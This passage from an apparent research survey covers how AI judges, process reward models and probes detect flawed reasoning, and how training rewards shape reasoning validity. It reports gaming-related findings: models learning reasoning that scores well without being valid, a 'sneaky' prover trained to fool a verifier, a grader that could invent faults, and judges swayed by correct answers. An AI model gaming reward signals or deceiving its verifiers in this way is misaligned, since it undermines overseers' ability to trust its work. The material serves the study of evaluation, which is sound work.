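The CRV experiments used Llama 3.1 8B on artificial arithmetic and Boolean logic problems and on GSM8K. A program labelled the steps in the artificial problems as correct or wrong. A larger Llama model labelled the GSM8K steps, and people checked many of its labels. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks wrong steps above correct ones, and 0.5 is again equivalent to guessing.

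| Task | AUROC of CRV | AUROC of the best other method | Correct steps flagged when CRV finds 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| Boolean logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

CRV was best on all three tasks, but only the arithmetic result is strong. On GSM8K, CRV would have to wrongly flag four out of five correct steps to find nearly all the errors. False alarms are an even bigger problem in Boolean logic, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong, so almost all the steps it flagged would be correct ones.

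Ordinary probes on the activations scored only 0.53 to 0.56, far below what Bangera and Gupta found for planted errors in OLMo. The models and methods differ, but it may also be easier for a model to represent a planted error than one it has just made.

Zhao and colleagues trained the classifier on one task and applied it to the others. The patterns associated with errors were highly specific to each kind of task, so a detector trained on arithmetic cannot be relied on to find errors in other reasoning. They also corrected some of the model's faulty steps by changing the activity of individual features, which is evidence that those features helped cause the errors. CRV requires full access to the network and too much computation for routine use, and they present it as a research tool for studying why steps go wrong.

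## How well automatic judges detect flawed reasoning

When a program can't check the reasoning steps, most studies use an AI judge or a process reward model to find the flawed ones. These tools locate many errors in mathematical solutions, but they do much worse on false positives, which are flawed solutions that end in the right answer.

### How judges and reward models score a step

An AI judge is usually a general language model with a grading prompt. It reads the question and the solution, then writes an assessment that ends with a verdict, such as a grade, a yes or no, or the number of the first wrong step.

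A process reward model is a language model trained further on labelled steps. To score step i, it typically reads the question and steps 1 to i, then estimates the probability that step i is correct. The user sets a threshold, often 0.5. The first step that scores below the threshold is the predicted first error, and a solution passes only if no step scores below it. For the cafeteria response "23 − 20 = 4. 4 + 6 = 9", scores of 0.2 and 0.1 would place the first error at step 1. Some newer reward models write an analysis before scoring a step, so they work much like AI judges.

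A scorer that reads only up to the current step can't account for later corrections. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found in *GPRM* that such a scorer misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases. When it also read the later steps, this fell to 15.7%, largely because it stopped marking exploratory detours as errors.

### Labels from people and labels from sampling

People made the labels in PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000. To avoid that expense, many developers use an automatic method called Monte Carlo estimation:

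1. Cut a solution after step t.
2. Have a language model continue from there several times.
3. Label step t with the share of continuations that reach the correct final answer.

Labeling a step by the share of continuations that reach the right answer can mark a bad step as good. Suppose a solution to the cafeteria problem starts with 23 − 20 = 4, and a model continues it eight times. Five continuations notice the mistake, recalculate and answer 9. One writes 4 + 6 = 9, so a second mistake cancels the first. The other two answer 10. Six of the eight answers are right, so the false step gets a label of 0.75.

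With a stronger model, this method gives high labels to more flawed steps, because the model repairs more mistakes. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) suspect in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that this is especially common when a step is invalid only because an earlier one is missing or out of order, since a strong model can easily fill the gap. The method can also give a correct step a low label if the problem is too hard for the model to finish. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that such a label measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct.

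The table compares reward models on two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, using scores that Zhang and colleagues collected.

| Reward model | Source of the step labels | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Sampled continuations | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | People | 38.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPRM-14B | A stronger model's analyses, then hard examples from PRM800K | 75.8 | 74.6 |

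The model with sampled labels did worst, but this is weak evidence against sampled labels because the underlying language models differ. The two models with human labels are 18 points apart on ProcessBench, a bigger gap than between Llemma and Math-Shepherd. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) makes a closer comparison. A reward model trained on Monte Carlo labels was worse at finding errors, on all four parts of ProcessBench, than one trained on labels based on how much information a step carries about the correct answer.

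Reward models do not always need human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one that was trained without any step labels and beat an AI judge by 8 to 14 points across the parts of ProcessBench. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on pseudo-labels, which are automatic substitutes for human labels, scored very low.

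### Tests of finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench contains solutions by 12 language models to mathematics problems ranging from school level to olympiads. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct. A tool has to name exactly that step, or say that there is no error. If E is its accuracy on flawed solutions and C its accuracy on correct ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

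F1 = 2EC ÷ (E + C)

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of correct solutions a judge recognises and the share of first errors it locates, so it is low if either share is low. On one set of olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct recognised 96.3% of the correct solutions but located only 19.0% of the first errors, so its F1 is 31.7.

PRMBench instead uses planted errors. A language model inserted mistakes of chosen types into correct solutions, and people checked them. The tool being tested has to judge every step. The planted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own.

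Both benchmarks cover only mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the ProcessBench task to four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning, with 3,595 solutions by 15 models. Three annotators looked for the first error in each solution, then exchanged reasons over two rounds if they disagreed. In the final data set, all three agreed on 76% of solutions and two agreed on the rest. The table gives F1 scores on both benchmarks, with thinking mode switched on for the general models.

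| Tool | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (reward model) | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 45.4 |
| VersaPRM (reward model with training beyond mathematics) | 51.5 | 34.1 |

The best reward model nearly matches the general models in mathematics but falls far behind them elsewhere. Small differences in the ProcessBench column mean little, since Zhang and colleagues list a score of 87.9 for OpenAI's much older o1-mini. The ranking probably depends on prompts and settings as well as on the models' ability.

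The tools also fail in different ways. On flawed solutions in LSR-Ben, the four best reward models missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models (with thinking off). For errors in outside knowledge, such as a false fact about biology, the reward models missed 67%. GPT-5.5 missed only 18% of all first errors, but in 42% of flawed solutions it flagged a step before the real error. A reward model trained on mathematics would therefore be poorly suited to auditing medical traces, and GPT-5.5 would overcount wrong steps.

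Scores also drop when the solutions come from stronger models. For Hard2Verify, mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. The mathematicians counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient support. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 at finding the first error on Hard2Verify, less than half its ProcessBench score, and GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct.

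### Planted flaws with the right answer

A flawed solution often ends in a wrong answer. A judge that solves the problem itself can then reject the solution without finding the bad step, though it would still have to guess where the error is. To remove this shortcut, Sun, Yeo and colleagues built the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning data set (VAIR). They took sound solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning in each in one of four ways while keeping the original answer. They then checked all 1,001 altered solutions by hand.

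| Flaw | How they made it | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Remove a fact from the question | The question doesn't give the size of a class, but the solution starts from 24 students | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | The solution adds 22 and 11 before working out either number | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Delete an essential step | A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution goes straight from 60 and 20 to a distance of 25 miles between the stops | 228 |
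| Circular reasoning | Have Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the answer | There must be 20 trucks, because with any other number this would not be the collection described | 256 |

Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 means entirely correct. Any lower grade counted as detecting the flaw. The prompt included graded solutions showing that shuffled steps and invented premises deserve low grades. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one with sound solutions and one with solutions whose reasoning and answer were both wrong.

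The researchers gave the same tasks to 195 adults in the United States with at least a high school education. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, using the same grading rules as the models.

| Task | People | Nine reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 80.8% | 94.7% or more |
| Accept a sound solution | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Reject a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
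| Reject a flawed solution with the right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

OpenAI's o1 rejected 25.2% of the flawed solutions, the lowest rate of any model. GPT-5 rejected 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 about 54%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 79% and Claude Fable 5, the best, 83.4%. Most models caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing.

People were 6.3 points worse at rejecting flawed solutions than at solving problems, a much smaller gap than in any of the models. Claude Fable 5 was still a better judge than people overall, rejecting more of the flawed solutions and accepting more of the sound ones. People were also tested only on school problems from GSM8K, while the models' results include harder problems from MATH, on which the models did worse.

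Some of the flaws are debatable. People were close to chance at detecting missing steps, perhaps because many readers would accept a solution that skips an easy subtraction. Even circular reasoning can contain a valid check. In one problem, a collector has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution surrounds its answer with invented principles, but it also includes the remark that 20, when doubled for the cars, completes the 60. GPT-6 Astra read that remark as the equation t + 2t = 60 and gave the solution full marks. The researchers count that grade as a failure because the solution never derives the answer, but the remark does confirm that 20 is correct. A low score on VAIR therefore partly reflects a more lenient standard.

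Four specialised scoring models, three of them process reward models, had similar trouble, rejecting between 42% and 68% of the flawed solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected the most, more than GPT-5 did, but it also rejected 21% of the sound solutions. None of the four detected more than 49% of the missing steps.

### Evidence that a correct answer sways the verdict

The judges' traces suggest why they miss flaws. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted the traces (or summaries, where the full text was unavailable) by how the judge had worked. Many judges solved the problem first and compared answers. Some then overlooked the flaw, while others noticed something odd but excused it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, excused the missing step in the cycling problem by supposing that the student had done it "internally". Such excuses mostly disappeared when the final answer was wrong. The sorting was only moderately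 reliable, agreeing with human labels about 74% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also examined the internals of four open models. For gpt-oss-20B, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token of each solution, before the model began assessing it. The training set contained sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. On new examples of these two kinds, the probe was right about 89% of the time. On flawed solutions that the model had accepted, it did worse than chance.

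This probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the solution's validity, because the two always matched in its training set. A second probe, whose training set included flawed solutions that the model had accepted, still could not tell them from sound ones. Its failure is better evidence that the model did not clearly represent these flaws, at least in a form that a simple probe can read.

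Other probes estimated the probability that the model represented a solution as valid at successive points in its assessment. For flawed solutions that the model eventually accepted, this estimate began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict.

To test whether the correct answer caused this, the researchers used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted, added 1 to the final answer, and recorded the model's activations at the answer's tokens. They then inserted these activations while the model read the original solution, so that it processed the correct answer as though it were wrong. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

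| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

More than half of the accepted solutions were therefore accepted because their answer was correct. This does not prove that the answer made the model overlook the flaw, since a judge that missed the flaw for some other reason would also reject the solution once the answer looked wrong. But after patching, the models' traces contained more criticism of the reasoning and fewer excuses for it, which suggests that the answer also affects how closely a judge examines the steps.

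### CoT-Pass@k

Wen and colleagues, whose theorem says that GRPO favours valid reasoning, built a stricter version of pass@k around an AI judge. If r of n responses to a question are right, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. CoT-Pass@k uses the same formula as pass@k, but r counts only the responses with the right answer and reasoning that the judge approves. If 4 of 64 responses have the right answer and the judge approves the reasoning in one of them, pass@16 is 69% and CoT-Pass@16 is 25%. At k = 64 both are 100%, because all the responses are included and one approved response is enough.

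Wen and colleagues wanted to settle a dispute about RLVR, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Earlier work had found that a trained model beats its base model on a single attempt, but that the base model catches up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base model had reached many of its extra correct answers through flawed reasoning.

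Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each response with a correct answer three times, and they reported results for responses approved in any, most or all of the three assessments. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up on pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@k at every k up to 1,024. The two models differed little on two easier problem sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR can extend what a model is able to reason through in both mathematics and coding.

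One of the base model's false positives was on a problem asking how many rectangles can be drawn inside a regular 12-sided polygon along its sides and diagonals. The model considered only 36 of the lines, counted all 630 pairs of them regardless of whether they could form a rectangle, and halved that to get the correct answer, 315. The judge found these errors, but they don't show how many others it missed. Missed errors in the trained model's responses would make RLVR look better than it is.

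### An audit of the CoT-Pass@k judge

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, measured what the judge misses. They took 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and used a program to make four damaged copies of each. Three judges, including the one from the original study, each assessed every solution and copy three times, using that study's prompt with small additions for the other languages. The table shows the share of solutions that received more approvals than rejections.

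| Version | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| One number changed mid-trace | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| Last quarter of the trace deleted, answer kept | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Final answer changed | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Answer changed everywhere in the trace | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Changing one number in the reasoning trace had no measurable effect on the judges' approval, and deleting its last quarter had only a small one. The two larger judges approved far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong. They approved more of these if the same wrong number appeared throughout the trace, so agreement between the trace and the answer strongly influenced them. The original judge approved most solutions with wrong answers, whether or not the wrong number appeared throughout the trace.

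A judge that approves nearly every response with a right answer would make CoT-Pass@k almost equal to pass@k. With 64 responses per question and Qwen3.6 as the judge, Taşaltı and colleagues found that the gap between the two scores averaged 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models but 4.1 for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. When two Qwen3.5 models were given a larger token budget, their pass@64 on the English AIME rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, while the gap stayed at zero.

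A smaller gap could also mean that the newer models reason better. The judge approved 61.6% of the older models' correct responses and 94.8% of the newer models', so it does not approve everything. It may detect crude errors like the one in the rectangle problem but miss subtle ones, in which case both explanations could be partly true. The audit did not have people grade the newer models' reasoning, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes.

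The way the measure is calculated also shrinks the gap. At k = 64, a question counts as solved if the judge approves at least one correct response, and the newer models usually gave dozens. But among questions with the same number of correct responses, the older models still had the larger gap.

The audit therefore undermines the conclusion that the trained model's approved traces are sound, but it does not overturn Wen and colleagues' comparison, which used an older base model whose flawed responses the judge often rejected. How much the reasoning improved remains uncertain, and a small gap in newer models is not evidence that they reason well.

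### Whether one altered number does any harm

The judges could be right to approve clean and altered traces at nearly the same rate if the alterations did no damage. The solutions were long, with medians of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens on the competition problems. The program changed one number after the solver had finished, so the later steps still used the original value. In the cafeteria problem, the result would be "23 − 20 = 4. 3 + 6 = 9", which looks more like a typing error than a broken argument. The altered number might also belong to an abandoned attempt, or the trace might check the calculation again later. *InT* counts only errors that disrupt the reasoning, so many of these traces would still be acceptable under its definition.

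Taşaltı and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check by hand whether later steps depended on each altered number. They argue that this gap cannot explain why two judges approved wrong answers more often when the trace agreed with those answers. That is a real failure, but CoT-Pass@k excludes solutions with wrong answers before the judge's verdict counts. The tests that deleted the last quarter of a trace don't settle the matter either, because in a long trace that part may only recheck a finished solution.

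Altering a number in a trace changed the two larger judges' approval rates by no more than about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If a tenth of the alterations had broken the argument, a judge that caught them all would have lowered its approval rate by almost 10 points. So either far fewer than a tenth broke the argument, or the judges caught at most about 15% of those that did. Length alone doesn't explain this, since the judges also missed the changes in the Portuguese exam solutions, which had a median length of 3,700 tokens.

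VAIR is stronger evidence that judges miss important flaws, because its solutions are mostly short and the researchers checked each one. But neither study planted an error in a long trace and confirmed that the conclusion depended on it. Puduppully and colleagues' iGSM problems could supply such cases, because their program already identified hundreds of traces in which a wrong step led to a right answer. A judge could grade those alongside valid traces of the same length.

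### Checks for a judge-based measure

The first check should be whether a judge detects errors planted in solutions that still reach the right answer. The errors need to matter to the argument and cover several types, since a judge that catches circular reasoning can still miss a deleted step. This check takes relatively little compute, as Taşaltı and colleagues used about a sixth as many judge tokens for their planted errors as their main judge used to compare old and new models.

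The judge also has to grade clean solutions, because one that rejects everything would catch every planted error. If a judge flags a share s of flawed traces and a share f of sound ones, its reported rate can be corrected:

true share of flawed traces = (reported share − f) ÷ (s − f)

For example, if a judge with s = 0.6 and f = 0.1 flags 30% of traces, the formula gives a true share of 40%. When s and f are nearly equal, as with the altered numbers in the audit, the formula can't recover the true share because the reported share contains no information about that type of error. Requiring several assessments to agree doesn't necessarily help. When the original CoT-Pass@k judge had to approve a solution all three times, it accepted 36% of the clean solutions and 42% of those with an altered number.

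Judges should work without the answer key, as in one of the controls in the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues. A judge that can solve the problem itself, as the models in the VAIR study could, needs a further safeguard, such as checking one part of the argument at a time. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. A judge then checked each module separately, assuming that the results the module relied on were correct.

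On Hard2Verify, this modular method and a judge reading the whole proof both found about 90% of the wrong steps when each ran eight times, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. It also found more of the 109 known errors in 100 mathematics research papers. Both methods flagged a step if any run marked it wrong, so more runs found more errors but also raised more false alarms.

People should grade a random sample of both approved and rejected traces, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Checking only rejected traces, or only striking examples, can't reveal what the judge missed. Agreement between two AI judges can't replace this check, since both may be basing their verdicts on the final answer. The sample also shows whether natural errors are easier or harder to catch than planted ones, which affects the value of s in the formula. The graders need to know the subject and agree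 beforehand on whether an omitted step counts as an error.

A comparison of a model before and after training should use the same judge, prompt and questions for both versions. Training can also change how often the judge errs, so the planted errors and the human sample should cover traces from both versions.

Trace length can distort the result even when the judge makes no wrong decisions. In the audit, Gemma 4 ran out of tokens on 33% to 54% of its assessments of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. Gemma 4 can't approve a trace if it doesn't finish the assessment. With thinking mode on, these unfinished assessments could account for up to 93% of the gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 measured with Gemma 4 as the judge. Researchers should report unfinished assessments separately, because otherwise a model whose traces became longer could appear to reason worse.

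## Training models to produce valid reasoning

Developers can reward a model for more than its final answer. In most experiments that tried this, the reasoning improved by some measure, and accuracy usually stayed level or rose. However, the researchers often measured the reasoning with the same tool that had supplied the reward, so the model may have learned to write reasoning that the tool scores highly, whether or not it is valid.

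### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One method gave feedback only on final answers. The model started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers trained it to imitate the solutions with correct answers, then repeated the cycle. Another method gave feedback on the steps by training the model to imitate solutions that people had written.

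They also trained two scorers to rate each step of a solution. One learned from human labels of the steps, and the other learned only from whether the final answer was right. Human raters then checked the steps of 200 correct answers from each model for errors.

| Training | Method of choosing among 96 responses | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
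| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then answers alone | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answers alone | Answer-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Answer-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer-trained scorer as the reward, no human solutions | Answer-trained scorer | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two models were almost equally accurate, but the one trained on answers alone made step errors in more of its correct solutions. In one, it wrote that "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right number of masks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. If only errors that both raters marked count, the rates are 7.9% for the model trained on answers alone and 4.8% for the other. If errors that either rater marked count, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

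The last row is surprising because that scorer was trained without labels showing which steps were right. Its ratings still agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. Schumann and Riezler saw a similar effect with a small Llama model on the AQuA mathematics questions. Among responses that agreed on the answer, one picked at random had valid reasoning 47% of the time, compared with 67% for one picked by a scorer trained on answers.

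Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. On multiple-choice medical questions, where a right answer is weak evidence that the explanation is correct, such a scorer would probably learn to approve some false steps.

### Correct solutions that people struggled to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can check a model's solutions. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

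Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. With so little time, the length of the solutions alone could explain part of the difference. The result shows that the solutions became harder to check, but not that more of them were invalid.

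To keep solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
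3. The next verifier learns from both kinds of solution.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions just as well as those the model wrote before training, and the model was much more accurate than at the start. However, it was less accurate than the model trained on answers alone, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". People judged the solutions, while the reward came partly from a small model, so the judge and the reward were clearly different. But a solution still counted as correct if its final answer was right, so a convincing solution with flawed reasoning could earn full reward.

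Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose using two models to avoid the loss of accuracy. They train a solver only for correct answers, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easy to check. A translated solution may be valid without being faithful, because the solver may have reached its answer in another way.

### A rubric for each problem

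The rubric reward in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* grades the whole solution against a checklist written for that problem. The researchers built and used it as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the checklist. It might require the solver to check that a division is allowed, or to prove a general claim instead of testing a few cases.
2. Gemini uses the checklists to grade a varied set of solutions from 0 to 10.
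3. A small Qwen3 model learns to give the same grades.
4. That model's grade replaces the outcome reward while another copy of the small Qwen3 model trains on about 9,000 problems.

The rubric-trained model was more accurate than the model trained on outcome rewards. With 1,024 attempts per problem on the 2024 AIME, it found at least one right answer for about 84% of problems, compared with about 58% for the outcome-trained model. It found at least one right answer with reasoning the judge also accepted for 63% of problems, compared with 27%. It also did better on the three other mathematics benchmarks.

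The mix of flaws behind correct answers changed too.

| Flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step (a correct result with no derivation) | 175 | 50 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

The researchers attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more places for a slip.

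Gemini wrote the checklists, supplied the grades that the reward model learned from, and then judged the trained models' reasoning. Because the judge so closely resembled the reward, it could have favoured the rubric-trained model. The researchers had people check Gemini's verdicts. Its F1 score for detecting flawed solutions was 0.90, and it showed no preference for the rubric-trained model, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

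The reward model is less accurate than Gemini. Of the correct answers that it scored 0 out of 10, 98% had flawed reasoning, but so did 18% of those that it scored 10 out of 10. Training can therefore reinforce any flaw that the reward model routinely misses. The reward model also stays fixed while the model in training changes, so it may score new but valid approaches too low. The researchers did not test Gemini as a direct grader without checklists, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the checklists and how much from Gemini's ability.

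### Rewards for causal importance and sufficiency

A rubric requires a strong model to write it. Yu and colleagues instead added one of their own measures to the outcome reward:

reward = score for the answer + SR, or score for the answer + CIR

SR (sufficiency) is 1 if a second model reading the trace gives the same answer whether or not it also sees the question. CIR (causal importance) is higher the more the trace affects the model's own answer. To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length instead of after every token.

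Rewarding either measure raised it and generally also raised the other, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. This method required no examples from a stronger model, unlike the one that began with traces from o3-mini. But the extra reward gives the model no new information about how to solve a task, and it did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero.

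Here the training reward was also the measure used to evaluate the traces. Yu and colleagues were concerned that a model could raise SR by repeating the question in its trace, since the second model would then see the question either way. They scored the traces again with a stricter version of SR that deletes paraphrases of the question, and sufficiency still improved. This rules out repeating the question as the cause of the improvement, but it doesn't rule out other ways of inflating the score.

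SR doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. With the equal weights that worked best, a wrong answer whose trace clearly points to it earns 1, the same as a right answer with an insufficient trace. The method makes traces more informative and gives them more influence on the answer, so errors become easier to find. It doesn't directly make errors less common, because neither measure tests validity.

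### Discounting questions the model cannot solve

Schumann and Riezler changed the reward without grading any traces. Their earlier analysis had found that when a model rarely gets a multiple-choice question right, its right answers are mostly lucky guesses. They therefore multiply each response's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, by the estimated probability that the model can do better than guessing on that question:

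adjusted advantage = probability that the question is solvable × (reward − average reward of the group)

Suppose the model writes 32 responses to a question with five options, and 3 are right. The ordinary advantage of a right response is 1 − 3/32, or 0.91. The question has only about an 8% chance of being solvable, so the adjusted advantage is 0.07. If 12 responses are right, the chance is about 99%, and the advantage only falls from 0.63 to 0.62. The model then learns little from answers that are probably guesses and more from questions it can partly solve.

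The table compares results from ordinary training and the adjusted version, averaged over three training runs. The mathematics model is a small Llama trained on AQuA. The image model is the 8-billion-parameter Aya, trained to identify where or when a photograph was taken.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary → adjusted | Correct answers with valid reasoning, ordinary → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 58.9% → 59.5% | 63.7% → 65.0% |
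| MATH | 62.5% → 62.6% | 46.3% → 50.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.4% → 78.2% | 71.2% → 73.5% |
| Location of a photograph | 55.6% → 56.0% | 50.2% → 55.2% |
| Year of a photograph | 52.8% → 53.4% | 52.7% → 57.5% |

Reasoning validity improved by one to five points, and accuracy by less than one point. The AI judge that assessed the reasoning played no part in the reward, so the models could not learn which reasoning it would rate highly. This makes the evidence cleaner than in the rubric experiment, though the gains are much smaller and each validity figure comes from only 200 questions. Both improvements were statistically significant in a test across all the mathematics runs and data sets.

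The adjusted model's answers were less varied, so it was somewhat less likely to get at least one of four attempts right. The method also can't detect a shortcut that works reliably. If invalid reasoning leads to the right answer in 12 of 32 responses, the question looks solvable, and training reinforces the shortcut almost as strongly as before.

### Reasoning that another model can continue

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward a trace if another model can use it. They cut the trace at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and have a smaller model, the receiver, continue from there. The "transfer reward" is 1 if the receiver reaches the right answer. In the main experiment, this reward counted ten times as much as the reward for the model's own answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and used Qwen2.5-3B, with its weights fixed, as the receiver.

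| Test | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, with transfer reward | Majority vote of 64, outcome reward | Majority vote of 64, with transfer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 89.4% | 92.0% | 92.9% | 94.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 11.6% | 14.8% | 18.9% | 21.1% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0% | 45.0% | 59.8% | 63.4% |

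Accuracy rose in the Qwen experiments but fell by five points for Llama, although Llama's majority-vote accuracy improved. With this method, Qwen matched the final MATH-500 accuracy of ordinary training after about 40 steps instead of 100, though each step required about 7% more computation.

Lee and colleagues also tracked how well the receiver could continue the traces during training. With the outcome reward alone, the receiver's success rate fell late in training while the main model's accuracy stayed stable, so accuracy did not reveal that the traces had become less useful to another model.

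No person or AI judge assessed whether the steps were valid. The researchers used the same receiver to supply the reward and to measure how well the traces transferred. A receiver can succeed with a flawed trace by correcting its errors, a problem that also affects step labels from sampled continuations. If the trace is cut late, it may already contain the answer, which the receiver can copy. The transfer reward therefore favours reasoning that helps another model, even if that reasoning is invalid.

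### A proof grader and a check on the grader

An outcome reward doesn't work for most proofs, so for DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues trained a language model to grade them. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers then trained the grader to write an analysis of each proof and score it, rewarding it more the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

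A grader could still earn the full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 but inventing its faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had the mathematicians rate the grader's analyses as well, and used those ratings to train a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating. The second model's average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores for proofs stayed equally accurate. But the second model had also supplied part of the reward.

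The proof writer must produce a proof and then assess it. Before this training, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × grader's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − grader's score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The table shows the reward when the self-assessment gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer's own score | Reward |
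|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

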